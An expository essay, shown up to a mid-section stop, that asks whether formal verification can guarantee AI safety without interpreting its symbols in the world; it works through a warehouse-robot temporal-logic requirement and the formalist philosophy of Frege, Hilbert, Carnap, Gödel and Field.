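# Whether formal specifications of AI safety properties can be free of real-world content

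## What formal specifications are, and three questions about their content

A formal specification states a property that a system must have, in a language exact enough for a computer to apply its grammar and rules of inference. Engineers write them for microchips, operating systems and railway signals, and increasingly for systems that contain artificial intelligence. Formal verification means proving, by formal rules, that a mathematical description of a system satisfies the specification. Such a proof covers every situation that the description allows, while testing covers only the situations that the testers try.

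That generality attracts people who worry about AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes formal verification of security properties on the grounds that it guarantees that AI systems and the infrastructure around them "behave exactly as intended", though it adds that verification cannot eliminate all risks. How far such a guarantee reaches depends partly on an older philosophical question. A proof is an arrangement of symbols, but the people who want the guarantee care about robots, patients and power grids. Perhaps a specification can bear on safety as symbols alone, or perhaps it does so only through an interpretation, an assignment of things in the world to the symbols, which no proof supplies.

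### A requirement for a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries shelves around a warehouse where people also work, and its owner requires that it must never move while a person is within 0.5 m. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how things change over time. In one of them the requirement is:

G(moving → d ≥ 0.5)

The letter G, for "globally", means "at every moment of the run". "Moving" is a predicate, a symbol for a property, that is true at some moments and false at others. The arrow means "if … then". The letter d stands for the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest person, which varies from moment to moment, and ≥ means "greater than or equal to". The whole formula means that at every moment, if the robot is moving, the nearest person is at least half a metre away.

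A run of the robot is a sequence of moments, and the formula is true of a run when the part inside the brackets is true at each one. Three moments are enough to show how this works:

| Moment | moving | d | moving → d ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 2.0 | true |
| 2 | false | 0.3 | true |
| 3 | true | 0.4 | false |

At moment 2 someone stands very close to a parked robot, which the requirement allows because an "if … then" statement with a false first half counts as true. The run violates the requirement at moment 3, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. A robot that never moves always satisfies the formula, even though it may be useless. Whether half a metre is enough in practice depends on speed, braking and sensor delay, none of which the formula mentions. The formula also doesn't mention metres or people, which come from the English sentence that introduced d.

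"Safety" has a narrow meaning in this branch of computer science. A safety property rules out some bad event that, if it happened, would be detectable after finitely many steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the word in the broader sense common in AI research, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour. The robot requirement is a safety property in the narrow sense, and its owner hopes it is one in the broad sense too. "The robot eventually delivers its shelf" is not a safety property in the narrow sense, because after any finite wait the robot could still deliver the shelf later.

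Claims about every moment are hard to establish by testing. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) writes the safety of a program P as ∀x∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), which means that for every input x and every number of steps s, P does not commit a violation. Logicians call a statement like this Π₁ because it puts "for all" in front of a condition that a computer can check case by case. No list of good cases proves such a statement, although one bad case refutes it. The paper likens a system to a lucky guesser if it has passed every test but has no derivation of its safety statement.

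### Derivation and truth

Logicians build a formal language from an alphabet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), the alphabet contains constants (which work like names), variables, predicate letters, and signs such as ¬ ("not"), → ("if … then"), ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Grammatical rules determine which strings of these characters are formulas, and they allow no ambiguity. The English instruction "stop and sound the horn or call the supervisor" has two readings, but in a formal language the writer must choose one by placing brackets.

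An axiom is a sentence that serves as a starting point of a theory. A derivation is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets us infer "ψ" from "θ → ψ" and "θ". Γ ⊢ φ means that φ can be derived from the sentences in Γ. A formal system consists of a symbolic language, axioms and rules of inference.

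So far the symbols stand for nothing. An interpretation gives them something to stand for. It consists of a domain, which is any non-empty collection of objects, and an assignment: each constant gets an object from the domain, each one-place predicate gets a set of those objects, each two-place predicate a set of ordered pairs, and so on. Truth under the interpretation then follows clause by clause. "Ma" is true if the object assigned to a belongs to the set assigned to M, "¬Ma" is true if it does not, and a sentence beginning with ∀ is true if what follows holds for every object in the domain. An interpretation in which all of a theory's axioms are true is a structure for that theory. (Logicians usually say "model", a word that has other jobs in AI.)

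From the premises ∀x(Mx → Cx) and Ma, we can derive Ca in two steps. A rule for ∀ gives Ma → Ca from the first premise, and modus ponens then gives Ca. The domain could be the moments of the robot's shift, with M for the moments when it moves, C for those when the floor around it is clear, and a for noon. It could also be the whole numbers, with M for the multiples of four, C for the even numbers, and a for 12. The derivation is correct under both interpretations. Its steps are still correct if the robot moves at noon with somebody in its path, even though the first premise and the conclusion are then false.

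Derivability is a relation between strings, while truth also depends on a domain and an assignment. Soundness guarantees that any conclusion derivable from some premises is true under every interpretation that makes those premises true. Completeness, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1930, is the converse: if a conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes the premises true, it can be derived from them. Both theorems quantify over all interpretations, so neither singles out the warehouse. Soundness also doesn't establish that the premises are true.

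Completeness also implies that any consistent set of sentences, meaning one from which no contradiction follows, is true under some interpretation. The standard proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches it, builds that interpretation out of the language itself, using constants as the objects of the domain. So a consistent theory of robots is always true of something, but that may be only a collection of symbols, and the warehouse owner can't learn anything about the warehouse from consistency alone.

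### What a proof checker needs to know

Suppose the robot's control software contains a flag called "clear", and an engineer offers this proof of the requirement:

1. G(moving → clear)
2. G(clear → d ≥ 0.5)
3. G(moving → d ≥ 0.5)

Lines 1 and 2 are premises. Line 3 follows from them by a chaining rule, which lets us infer G(A → C) from G(A → B) and G(B → C). A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by the rule the proof cites. Here it substitutes "moving" for A, "clear" for B and "d ≥ 0.5" for C, then compares the results with the three lines, character by character. They match, so it accepts the proof.

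The program uses no information about what motion is or about d being a distance. If the engineer replaces "moving" with "paying" throughout and lets d stand for an account balance in thousands of pounds, the same three lines prove that a bank pays out only while the balance is at least five hundred pounds. If line 2 contained 0.7 instead of 0.5, the checker would need rules for ≥ and for numerals to get from "d ≥ 0.7" to "d ≥ 0.5", but it would apply those by shape too. Gödel described his own rules of inference similarly, as rules that a machine, or a person with no knowledge of mathematics, could apply.

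If d stands for the real distance to the nearest person, line 2 is a claim about cameras, lighting and the way people walk, and reading the software can't establish it. If d stands for a number in the robot's memory, an engineer may be able to prove line 2 from the code, but then line 3 is also about a number in memory. The checker accepts the same three lines in either case.

### Rule-following and neutrality of subject

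Calling a specification "formal" does not settle whether it has real-world content, because the word has several meanings. In *The Different Ways in which Logic is (said to be) Formal*, Dutilh Novaes (2011) counts at least eight uses of the word, in two clusters, one concerning forms and the other rules. For specifications, the important contrast is between following rules that can be applied without knowing what the symbols mean and holding true regardless of subject matter.

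The proof checker applies its rules without using the meanings of the symbols. MacFarlane (2000), in *What Does It Mean to Say That Logic Is Formal?*, calls this syntactic formality and points out that it is a property of how a subject is treated, not of the subject itself. Theories in economics and geometry can be put into this form as well as theories in logic. It is a much stronger condition for an inference to hold whatever its subject matter. The medieval logician John Buridan, whom MacFarlane discusses in *Abelard's Argument for Formality*, thought an inference met this condition only if it stayed valid however its descriptive words were replaced. "A man runs, therefore an animal runs" fails the test, because replacing "man" with "horse" and "animal" with "wood" makes it invalid. Yet a programmer could give a machine the rule "from 'a man runs', infer 'an animal runs'", and the machine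 would apply it without using the meanings of the words.

The step to line 3 of the robot proof is neutral about subject matter, because the chaining rule holds for any A, B and C. Line 2 and the requirement itself are not neutral, because they depend on what "clear", "moving" and d stand for. The argument that a specification has no real-world content because it is formal wrongly infers neutrality about subject matter from the fact that the rules can be applied without knowing what the symbols mean, and the robot requirement is a counterexample to that inference.

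MacFarlane separates three kinds of neutrality that philosophers often confuse: that logic supplies norms for all thinking, that it treats every object alike, and that it abstracts entirely from the meaning of concepts. Only the last would make logic empty of content. Immanuel Kant held that norms for all thinking had to be empty in this way. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, disagreed. He held that logic supplies norms for all thinking but still has concepts and content of its own.

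MacFarlane also argues that even the rules of pure logic need an application to be useful. A rule may label one string a "direct consequence" of another, but if the strings are only symbols, the label could just as well be "gabberdegock". The rule guides reasoning only when someone treats it as permission to infer. His test case is "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960. One rule allows the step from any statement S to "S tonk T", and another allows the step from "S tonk T" to T. Together they make every statement a consequence of every other. This is harmless in a game with symbols, but a proof checker that used the tonk rules for inference would accept a proof of the robot requirement from any premise. The problem with tonk becomes apparent only when someone asks whether its rules preserve truth.

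### Three questions about content

The question whether formal specifications of safety can be free of real-world content is really three questions:

1. Can a checker verify a proof without reference to the world?
2. Can a specification be about nothing in the world?
3. Can "this deployed AI is safe" follow from proofs alone?

Checking can be free of real-world content. The checker has to run on a physical computer, and computers fail, but the rules it applies don't refer to warehouses. The dispute is over the questions about content and deployment.

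Much depends on what it means for a specification to be "about nothing". A string with no interpretation is neither true nor false, and it is hard to see what would make it a requirement on robots rather than on banks. But a specification could have a subject outside the physical world. "The output list contains the same numbers as the input list, in ascending order" is a legitimate specification for a sorting program, and it seems to concern only lists and numbers. Anyone who thinks every specification has real-world content has to explain this case, while anyone who thinks safety specifications can be equally free of such content has to explain how a statement about numbers can protect a person. The disagreement is partly over what mathematical statements are about and partly over whether a formula's intended use is part of the specification.

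Even advocates of proof attach conditions when they discuss deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, a programme in which a verifier shows that an AI system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A rule that the AI must never cause harm to a human would need formal definitions of harm and causation, and they grant that neither is easy to formalise in general. They also list the gap between what designers specify and what they intend among the reasons to fear advanced AI. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* makes a similar point about sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers confine a program. If the ways out of a sandbox are few enough to list, a computer can check all of them, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the system in use.

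An engineer can state that match as another premise, as line 2 of the robot proof does for the flag and the distance. The new premise then needs its own support, and for a claim about cameras and people, that support has to include measurements taken in the warehouse.

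## Formalist philosophies of mathematics and what they say symbols are about

The specification of a sorting program seems to concern only lists and numbers, so whether it is about anything depends on whether mathematics is. Formalists try to explain mathematics through its symbols and the rules for handling them, without assuming a realm of numbers that the symbols describe. Some deny that mathematical symbols refer to anything, while others take mathematics to be a body of facts about symbols. David Hilbert, the most famous formalist, held that one part of mathematics has content and the rest does not.

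### Numbers as signs and arithmetic as a game

Term formalists hold that the expressions of arithmetic refer to symbols. Simons, in *Formalism*, quotes the mathematician Eduard Heine, who in 1872 identified numbers with tangible signs so that nobody could doubt that numbers exist. Game formalists hold that the symbols refer to nothing. For them, writing "2 + 3 = 5" is a legal move in a game, and there is no further question of whether it is true. The move "3 + 1 = 0" is legal in arithmetic modulo 4, where counting starts again at 0 after 3, but illegal in ordinary arithmetic. A game formalist sees no conflict between the two arithmetics because they are different games, like chess and draughts.

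Both views are attractive because they seem to do without abstract objects. Ordinary mathematics contains theorems that infinitely many numbers, sets and functions exist, and nobody can see or touch any of them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011) points out that term formalism does little to avoid such objects. There are infinitely many numerals, most of which nobody will ever write down, so a theory about all of them is also about abstract patterns.

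In 1885 Gottlob Frege compared the rules of arithmetic with those of chess to criticise formalism. In 1898 Johannes Thomae, his colleague in Jena, used the same comparison to defend it. Thomae described arithmetic as a game with signs that one may call empty, because within the game they have no content beyond their behaviour under the rules. Frege attacked this view for almost fifty pages in the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1903), taking "signs" to mean marks of ink or chalk. Lawrence (2023), in *Frege, Thomae, and Formalism*, argues that Frege misread Thomae, whose main examples of signs were infinite decimals, which nobody can write out. On this reading, Thomae meant that a mathematician can treat the objects in some domain purely as things to add and multiply, and set aside everything else about them until later. A chess player similarly stops thinking of a piece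 as brown and wooden and starts thinking of it as a bishop. The cruder position that Frege attacked still matters, because anyone who calls a specification "just symbols" is close to it.

### Frege's objection that games have no applications

Frege objected that a mathematician can't create a number just by introducing a sign for the solution of an equation. Someone could just as well introduce a sign for a number that solves both x + 1 = 2 and x + 2 = 1, and the usual rules would then give 1 = −1. The mathematician therefore has to show that the rules are consistent. Frege also insisted on distinguishing a game from its theory. The theory of chess includes the theorem that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate, which no arrangement of pieces on a board expresses. Even if chess has no content, its theory does, and the theory of a formal system is itself mathematics.

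Frege's best-known objection, in section 91, is about how people apply arithmetic. A chess position states nothing, so nothing about anything else follows from it, but people use arithmetic to draw conclusions about planets and populations. Frege held, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that arithmetic is a science and not a game only because people can apply it. Suppose a warehouse has two people in aisle A, three in aisle B and nobody in both. If "2 + 3 = 5" is only a permitted arrangement of marks, it is hard to see why anyone should expect to find five people in the two aisles.

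Thomae had a partial answer. He wrote that the rules of chess are arbitrary, whereas simple axioms let people connect the rules of arithmetic to things they perceive. He also recognised what nineteenth-century writers called "named" numbers, which come with a unit, as in three apples or 14.8 degrees. These have more than formal content. Lawrence traces the idea back to Immanuel Kant's account of algebra, in which a person translates a problem into signs, forgets what they stand for while working on them, and deciphers the result at the end. Hermann Hankel, whom Frege also criticised, thought similarly. According to Lawrence's *Frege, Hankel, and Formalism in the Foundations*, Hankel let mathematicians lay down any consistent rules for numbers, and held that objects given in experience can, but need not, correspond to the numbers. The number 3 corresponds to putting an object somewhere three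 times. Nobody can do this minus three times, but the rules for −3 still work.

The later formalists Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, in a 1947 manifesto, compared the formulas of mathematics to the beads of an abacus, which are useful without being true. They tried to describe grammar and proof using only physical marks, but they didn't explain why the formulas give the right answers. Rudolf Carnap admitted that a bare calculus is not enough. He noted that the rules of a formal arithmetic do not allow us to derive "in this room there are now two people present" from "Charles and Peter are in this room now and no one else". The step needs a definition of "2" that connects the numeral to counting.

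So the formalist can explain applications by adding sentences that connect the symbols to things. But people can get those sentences wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple case. Leave arithmetic as it is, but adopt these two connecting principles:

- The number of Fs is 0 if and only if there is exactly one F.
- The number of Fs is 1 if and only if there are no Fs.

Now suppose that one person is in aisle A and nobody is in aisle B. The first principle gives 0 as the number of people in A, and the second gives 1 as the number in B. The groups do not overlap, so the number of people in the two aisles together is 0 + 1 = 1. The second principle then implies that nobody is in either aisle. The arithmetic is correct, but a robot that relied on the result would drive toward the person in aisle A. Anyone who applies a calculus therefore needs some assurance that using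 it will not lead from true statements about the world to false ones.

### Hilbert's contentful and ideal statements

In the 1920s Hilbert looked for an assurance of this sort for the mathematics of the infinite. Bertrand Russell had derived a contradiction in this area in 1901, from the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. L. E. J. Brouwer and his followers wanted to give up large parts of accepted mathematics in response, but Hilbert wanted to keep all of it.

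Hilbert divided mathematical statements into two kinds. Finitary statements, such as 2 + 5 = 7, have content because they concern finite strings of signs that a person can look over and compare. Ideal statements concern infinite totalities, and Hilbert needed only formulas and rules to handle them. They are useful because they make proofs shorter. They are harmless if every finitary conclusion they help derive from finitary premises could also be reached by finitary reasoning alone.

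A consistent ideal system with enough arithmetic never proves a false statement of the form "every number passes test K", where K is some calculation. Suppose the number 1,000 fails the test. The system can carry out the calculation and prove that 1,000 fails, so if it also proved that every number passes, it would contain a contradiction. "This program commits no violation, on any input, after any number of steps" is a statement of this form, called a Π₁ statement. An engineer can therefore prove it using a set theory with very strong assumptions, and as long as that theory is consistent, the conclusion holds of the program as the formal language describes it.

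Hilbert hoped to prove consistency by finitary reasoning about the shapes of formulas, since formulas and derivations are finite strings and a formula differs from its negation by a single sign. Simons stresses that this reasoning ignores what the formulas mean but has a content of its own, since it is about formulas. He calls it simply untrue that Hilbert reduced mathematics to a game with meaningless symbols, though the charge is common.

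### The second incompleteness theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems that showed Hilbert's plan could not work in its original form. He assigned a number to every formula and every derivation, so that statements about derivations became statements about numbers. A system of arithmetic T can then express "no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in T". This sentence, called Con(T), is true exactly if T is consistent.

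By the second incompleteness theorem, if a system T is consistent, contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and has axioms that a machine can recognise, then T does not derive Con(T).

The proof, in outline, starts from the Gödel sentence, which Gödel constructed to be true exactly if T does not derive it. If T did derive it, T would also derive "the Gödel sentence is derivable", because checking a derivation is a calculation that can be carried out in T. That statement is equivalent to the negation of the Gödel sentence, so T would be inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not derive the Gödel sentence. This argument is elementary enough to be formalized in T, so T derives "if Con(T), then the Gödel sentence". If T also derived Con(T), it would derive the Gödel sentence by modus ponens and would therefore be inconsistent.

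Finitary reasoning, as far as anyone has made it precise, fits inside ordinary arithmetic, so it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent, let alone set theory. Gödel suggested that some finitary methods might resist formalisation, but nobody found a way to exploit this. Mathematicians did find consistency proofs that use stronger methods. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent using a form of induction that extends beyond the finite numbers into Georg Cantor's infinite ordinals, up to one called ε₀. Simons considers any worry about the consistency of ordinary mathematics long gone. Gödel's theorem does not revive that worry, but it implies that the grounds for believing a strong system consistent must include something the system's own rules do not provide.

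### Mathematics as a record of what follows from what

In 1951, Haskell Curry accepted that the theory of formal systems has content and proposed that mathematics is that theory. He held that an elementary statement of a formal system is true when it can be derived by the system's rules. "12 is even" then amounts to the claim that a certain formula is derivable in a certain system, which can be true or false. He wrote that the basic symbols could be "any objects we please". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this misdescribes what mathematicians do, because a topologist who makes a conjecture is wondering about spaces and cares about strings of symbols only when they help to prove something about spaces.

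Deductivists also take mathematics to record what follows from what, but they don't take it to be about derivations. On their view a theorem is a conditional: if some things satisfy the axioms, then the theorem holds of them. Hilbert prepared the way for this view in his 1899 book on geometry, which laid down axioms to find out what follows from them, without calling them self-evident. He and Frege corresponded about whether such axioms also settle what "point" and "line" refer to. Deductivists can easily answer Frege's objection about applications. If a warehouse floor satisfies the axioms of plane geometry closely enough, which surveyors can check, the theorems hold of it closely enough.

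Deductivists face the problem that if nothing satisfies the axioms, every theorem is true and so is its negation, since each is a conditional with a false "if" part. They also have to explain what "follows" means. If it means derivability, then the incompleteness theorems imply that for some arithmetical sentences, neither the sentence nor its negation follows from the axioms. Mary Leng, who thinks of mathematical theories somewhat as fictions, avoids this by treating "follows" as a matter of necessity, which she doesn't define further. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't count her as a formalist.

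Alan Weir, who wrote that encyclopedia entry, defends a descendant of the game view. As a first approximation, he counts a mathematical sentence as true if somebody has physically produced a derivation of it, and false if somebody has produced a derivation of its negation. The existence of the derivation makes the sentence true but is not part of its meaning. He compares this to "it's hot now", whose truth depends partly on the place and time, even though the speaker may know neither. On this view, mathematical sentences have meanings and truth values without requiring abstract objects.

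The statement that 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^2)))) + 1 is a prime number is a hard case for Weir. It fits on one line, but a proof or disproof probably needs more time and material than anyone will ever have, so on the first approximation of his view the statement is neither true nor false. Weir responds by allowing idealisation. He argues that if a formalist may assert that there are infinitely many primes without believing in abstract objects, she may assert in the same spirit that there are infinitely many derivations. He admits that most philosophers of mathematics still consider formalism hopeless, and that his version does not yet fully account for applications.

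### Carnap's claim that mathematics is without content

Carnap went furthest in denying that mathematics has content. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), he divided sentences into synthetic ones, which are about reality, and analytic ones, which the rules of a language make true whatever the facts are. He counted mathematics as analytic, and wrote that an analytic sentence "is without content". On this view, there is nothing for mathematics to get right, so everyone may choose whatever postulates and rules they like, and the only question is which choice is most convenient for science.

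Koellner (2022), in *Carnap on the Foundations of Logic and Mathematics*, separates a narrow sense of "syntax" from a wide one. Narrow syntax covers which strings are formulas and which lists are derivations, and a machine can check both. Wide syntax also covers which sentences of a language are analytic, which only a richer language can define. Carnap showed that the principle of mathematical induction is analytic in one of his languages, but his proof used a version of induction in the richer language. He acknowledged that the proof didn't establish that the principle is true. The claim that mathematics is empty of content therefore uses the wide sense of "syntax", while a proof checker works with narrow syntax.

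Koellner observes that the freedom to choose postulates extends even to very simple statements of arithmetic, including Π₁ statements. Suppose that T proves neither "this program never commits a violation" nor its negation. Either can then be added to T as an axiom without contradiction, so for Carnap the choice between them is one of convenience. But if the program did commit a violation after some number of steps, a calculation up to that step would prove this in T. Since T has no such proof, the program never commits a violation. Anyone who adopts the negation therefore has a consistent theory in which the program commits a violation at some point, although the actual program never does.

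Gödel worked on a reply from 1953 to 1959 but never published it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Philosophical Argument About the Content of Mathematics* sets out the argument from his drafts and a lecture. Rules are empty only if the sentences they certify are true whatever the facts are, so the rules must not imply any factual sentence and must therefore be consistent. A contradiction implies every sentence, because "A" gives "A or B" for any B, and "A or B" together with "not A" gives B. Inconsistent rules would therefore imply that the robot's path is both clear and blocked. But by the second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove that the rules of a strong system are consistent without mathematics that goes beyond them. Anyone who wants to establish that mathematics has no content must therefore first rely on a mathematical fact.

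Gödel also had practical use in mind. Engineers apply mathematical rules to the laws of elasticity and expect correct conclusions about how much a bridge can carry. He called rules "admissible" if they can be trusted in this way, and he thought it would be folly to expect arbitrarily chosen rules to be admissible.

Warren Goldfarb has defended Carnap against this. In 1934 Carnap recognised no facts prior to the choice of a language, so a test of whether the rules imply a "factual sentence" assumes a distinction he had given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this leaves no general difference between mathematics and empirical science, which is a strange result for an empiricist. It adds that people who design bridges or computers need to know that their calculus is safe to apply, and they can't learn this from a string derivable in some further calculus. *Hitting a Moving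 Target* (2019) is more sympathetic to both men. It defends Gödel's two main points against Carnap's 1934 book, but argues that Carnap's views had changed by the 1950s and met many of Gödel's wishes.

Gödel also noted that someone could believe in consistency from experience, because so much mathematics has been done for so long without a contradiction. That is a reasonable ground, but it makes consistency a well-supported hypothesis, so the claim that the rules are empty can be no more certain than that hypothesis.

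Gödel's argument gives good reason to think that strong formal systems have mathematical content, but it does not show that they have physical content. The fact that no derivation in T ends in 0 = 1 is about strings or numbers, not physical objects such as warehouses. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still hold that the specification of a sorting program has no physical content.

### Conservativeness

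Consistency is too weak a test for a theory that people will apply, because a consistent theory can contain false claims about the world. Conservativeness is stricter. Take a language L for statements about the world, and a theory M that may use extra symbols. M is conservative over L if the following holds for every set N of sentences of L and every sentence A of L:

If N together with M ⊢ A, then N ⊢ A.

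M may shorten the route to A, but it never makes a new statement about the world derivable. Suppose that L contains "moving" and "d ≥ 0.5" from the warehouse requirement, and that an engineer adds the new symbol "safe" in one of two ways:

- Conservative: G(safe ↔ d ≥ 0.5)
- Not conservative: G(moving → safe) and G(safe → d ≥ 0.5)

The first addition is an abbreviation. In any derivation that uses it, we can replace "safe" with "d ≥ 0.5". The added line then becomes a logical triviality, and any conclusion that did not contain "safe" is unchanged. The second addition yields G(moving → d ≥ 0.5) by the chaining rule. The engineer has then derived the whole safety requirement without measuring anything. The second addition is consistent, because both its sentences are true of a robot that never moves. While "safe" has no interpretation, neither sentence looks like a claim about the distance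 between robots and people. Prior's "tonk" is the extreme case of a non-conservative addition.

Hartry Field built a philosophy of mathematics on this property in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). He argued that mathematics can be useful in science without being true, as long as it is conservative over statements about non-mathematical things. (The restriction is needed because "there are exactly ten things" would contradict any theory with infinitely many numbers.) To support this, he restated Newton's theory of gravity without numbers, using relations among space-time points, such as one point lying between two others. Physicists could then use ordinary mathematics to derive conclusions about space-time from premises about space-time more quickly, without having to believe the mathematics. Field compared "2 + 2 = 4" to "Oliver Twist lived in London", which is correct only according to a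 story.

In 1983 Stewart Shapiro used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to object to Field's claim that mathematics is conservative. Field's physics is rich enough to encode arithmetic in the arrangement of points, so adding set theory makes new sentences about space-time derivable. Field answered that these sentences already followed from the physics, even though nobody could derive them from it. This is possible because the completeness theorem fails for the stronger logic that his physics used. Conservativeness can therefore be defined in terms of derivability or a wider notion of consequence, and a machine can only check derivations. Field's proofs that mathematics is conservative also used set theory, so Gödel's point about consistency applies to them as well.

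### The robot requirement under each position

Under term formalism, the robot requirement would be about the word "moving", and under game formalism a robot would have nothing to violate. For Curry, the verified result is that a formula is derivable, and for a deductivist, it is that the requirement holds wherever the premises do. Both results are true, but someone still has to check whether the premises hold in the warehouse. Weir's account covers only the mathematics in the proof, since no derivation makes it true that a person is half a metre away. Carnap would have called the logical steps empty and the premise about the cameras synthetic. Hilbert and Field supply the most useful standard, which is that the mathematics in a safety proof should be conservative, so that it adds no claims about robots or people. The requirement itself can't be conservative, because if it added nothing to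 a description of the robot, no robot fitting that description could violate it.

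## How far axioms fix what their terms refer to

The robot requirement adds something to a description of the robot only if "moving" refers to motion and d to a distance from people. An engineer might try to fix these references with axioms alone, by writing so many about motion, distance and people that nothing else could satisfy them. Nobody would then have to supply an interpretation from outside. Hilbert's 1899 book on geometry is the classic example of axioms that define their own terms. Frege objected that nobody could learn from such axioms what they are about, and later theorems showed how much of their interpretation they leave undetermined.

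### Geometry with replaceable words

From late antiquity to the eighteenth century, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's axiom about parallel lines from his other axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, Leibniz and others tried to do this by analysing the concept of a straight line, because they thought a proof could draw on what "straight" means. Hilbert did not allow this. He required a proof in geometry to remain a proof whatever meanings were given to "point", "line" and "lies on". He told Frege in a letter of 29 December 1899 that a theory is only a "scaffolding" of concepts, and that his points could be any system of things, for example "love, law, chimney-sweep". Pythagoras' theorem holds for any such system in which the axioms hold.

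Axioms of this kind still define something. The encyclopedia gives a toy theory with two axioms: there are at least two points, and every point lies on at least two lines. The ordinary plane satisfies both. So does an office where Ann and Bob each sit on the safety committee and the pensions committee, if we read "points" as employees, "lines" as committees, and "lies on" as "sits on". The axioms define a pattern that the plane and the office share, without singling out either. Philosophers call this implicit definition.

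Reinterpretation gave Hilbert a way to prove that something cannot be derived. Here are three of his statements about the points on a line, slightly simplified:

1. If B lies between A and C, then B lies between C and A.
2. Of any three points, exactly one lies between the other two.
3. Between any two points there is another point.

To find out whether statement 3 follows from the other two, let the points be the whole numbers and let "between" have its usual numerical sense. Statement 1 is true, since 5 lies between 3 and 9 and also between 9 and 3. Statement 2 is true, since one of any three different whole numbers lies between the other two. Statement 3 is false, since no whole number lies between 1 and 2. A derivation of statement 3 from statements 1 and 2 would therefore lead from two truths about whole numbers to a falsehood, which soundness rules out, so statement 3 is independent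 of the others. If a robot's software stores positions along an aisle in whole centimetres, those positions satisfy statements 1 and 2, but a proof that relies on statement 3 does not apply to them.

Hilbert proved the axioms of geometry consistent in the same way. He let "point" stand for certain pairs of real numbers and "line" for certain ratios of them, so that the axioms became theorems about real numbers. Any contradiction derived from the axioms would then translate into a contradiction about real numbers, so geometry is consistent if the theory of real numbers is.

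### Frege's pocket watch

Frege thought that the axioms of a mathematical theory are truths about a definite subject. In a reply to Hilbert dated 6 January 1900, he wrote that he did not know how to decide, given Hilbert's definitions, whether his pocket watch was a point. Patrick G quotes the letter in *alleged Hilbert quote*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics.

In *On the Foundations of Geometry* (1903, translated in 1960), Frege explained why he could not use Hilbert's axioms to decide whether his watch was a point. The first axiom is that two distinct points always determine a straight line. To apply it to the watch, Frege would need another object that he already knew to be a point, and he would have to know what "determine" and "straight line" mean. The other axioms raise the same problem. He compared the axioms to a system of equations with several unknowns,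 where nobody has shown that a solution exists or is unique.

Frege also compared a definition from arithmetic with axioms in Hilbert's style. Carl Friedrich Gauss defined two numbers as congruent modulo 3 if 3 divides the difference between them. By this definition, 2 and 8 are congruent, because their difference is 6. Frege then wrote some axioms for congruence: every number is congruent to itself; if one number is congruent to a second and the second to a third, the first is congruent to the third; and adding congruent numbers to congruent numbers gives congruent sums. These axioms do not determine whether 2 and 8 are congruent. They hold if "congruent" means "identical", in which case 2 and 8 are not congruent, and they also hold if every number is congruent to every other, in which case 2 and 8 are congruent.

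Frege argued that Hilbert had defined the wrong kind of concept. "Is a point" is true or false of objects, such as watches. If Hilbert's axioms define anything, they define a condition on concepts, which both the Euclidean concept of a point and the concept of a pair of numbers can meet. To show what goes wrong when the two levels are confused, Frege "defined" gods by two axioms, that every god is omnipotent and that there is at least one god. If that were a legitimate definition, it would prove that a god exists. An engineer can make the same mistake by introducing the term "safe state" with an axiom that a safe state is always within reach, because the axiom does not ensure that the robot has a safe state it can reach.

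Hilbert had already answered in his letter of 29 December that any theory applies to infinitely many systems of things. Whether the watch is a point therefore depends on which system is chosen. He extended this to physics, writing that the statements of the theory of electricity also hold of anything substituted for electricity and magnetism, as long as the substitutes satisfy the axioms. On this view, the watch can be a point. If it replaces one point of the ordinary plane and lies on all the lines that point lay on, the axioms still hold.

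Hilbert and Frege were largely answering different questions. Hilbert wanted to know what follows from what, for which it helps that the words have no fixed meaning, while Frege wanted to know what the axioms are true of. An engineer needs both answers, and usually gets the second from a comment in English, like the one that introduced d. Philosophers call such an informal explanation of a basic term an elucidation. Klev (2011) argues that Richard Dedekind, another founder of the axiomatic method, relied on elucidation to convey the sense of a science's basic terms, while Hilbert dismissed it.

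Frege also doubted that Hilbert had proved geometry consistent in the sense that mattered. The encyclopedia illustrates one reading of his doubt with the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". Written as Nj and ¬Dj, they are consistent: let j be 7, N the prime numbers, and D the numbers above 12. But nobody can have a nightmare without having a dream, so the claims the English sentences express are arguably inconsistent. Frege never produced an analysis that overturned any of Hilbert's results, and some scholars think he was confused about them. Still, the example matters for specifications, because a consistency checker will accept "the robot hit Ann" together with "the robot did not touch Ann" unless someone has added the axiom that hitting involves touching.

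### What Löwenheim and Skolem proved

Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair off their objects one to one so that every name and predicate matches. The plane with the watch in it is isomorphic to the ordinary plane. Isomorphic structures make the same sentences true, so no axioms can distinguish them. At most, a theory can fix its structure up to isomorphism, which means that all structures that satisfy it are isomorphic to one another. "There are exactly two things, and exactly one of them is moving" does this. Every structure that satisfies it has one object in the set assigned to "moving" and one outside it, but the objects may be a robot and a crate or the numbers 4 and 5.

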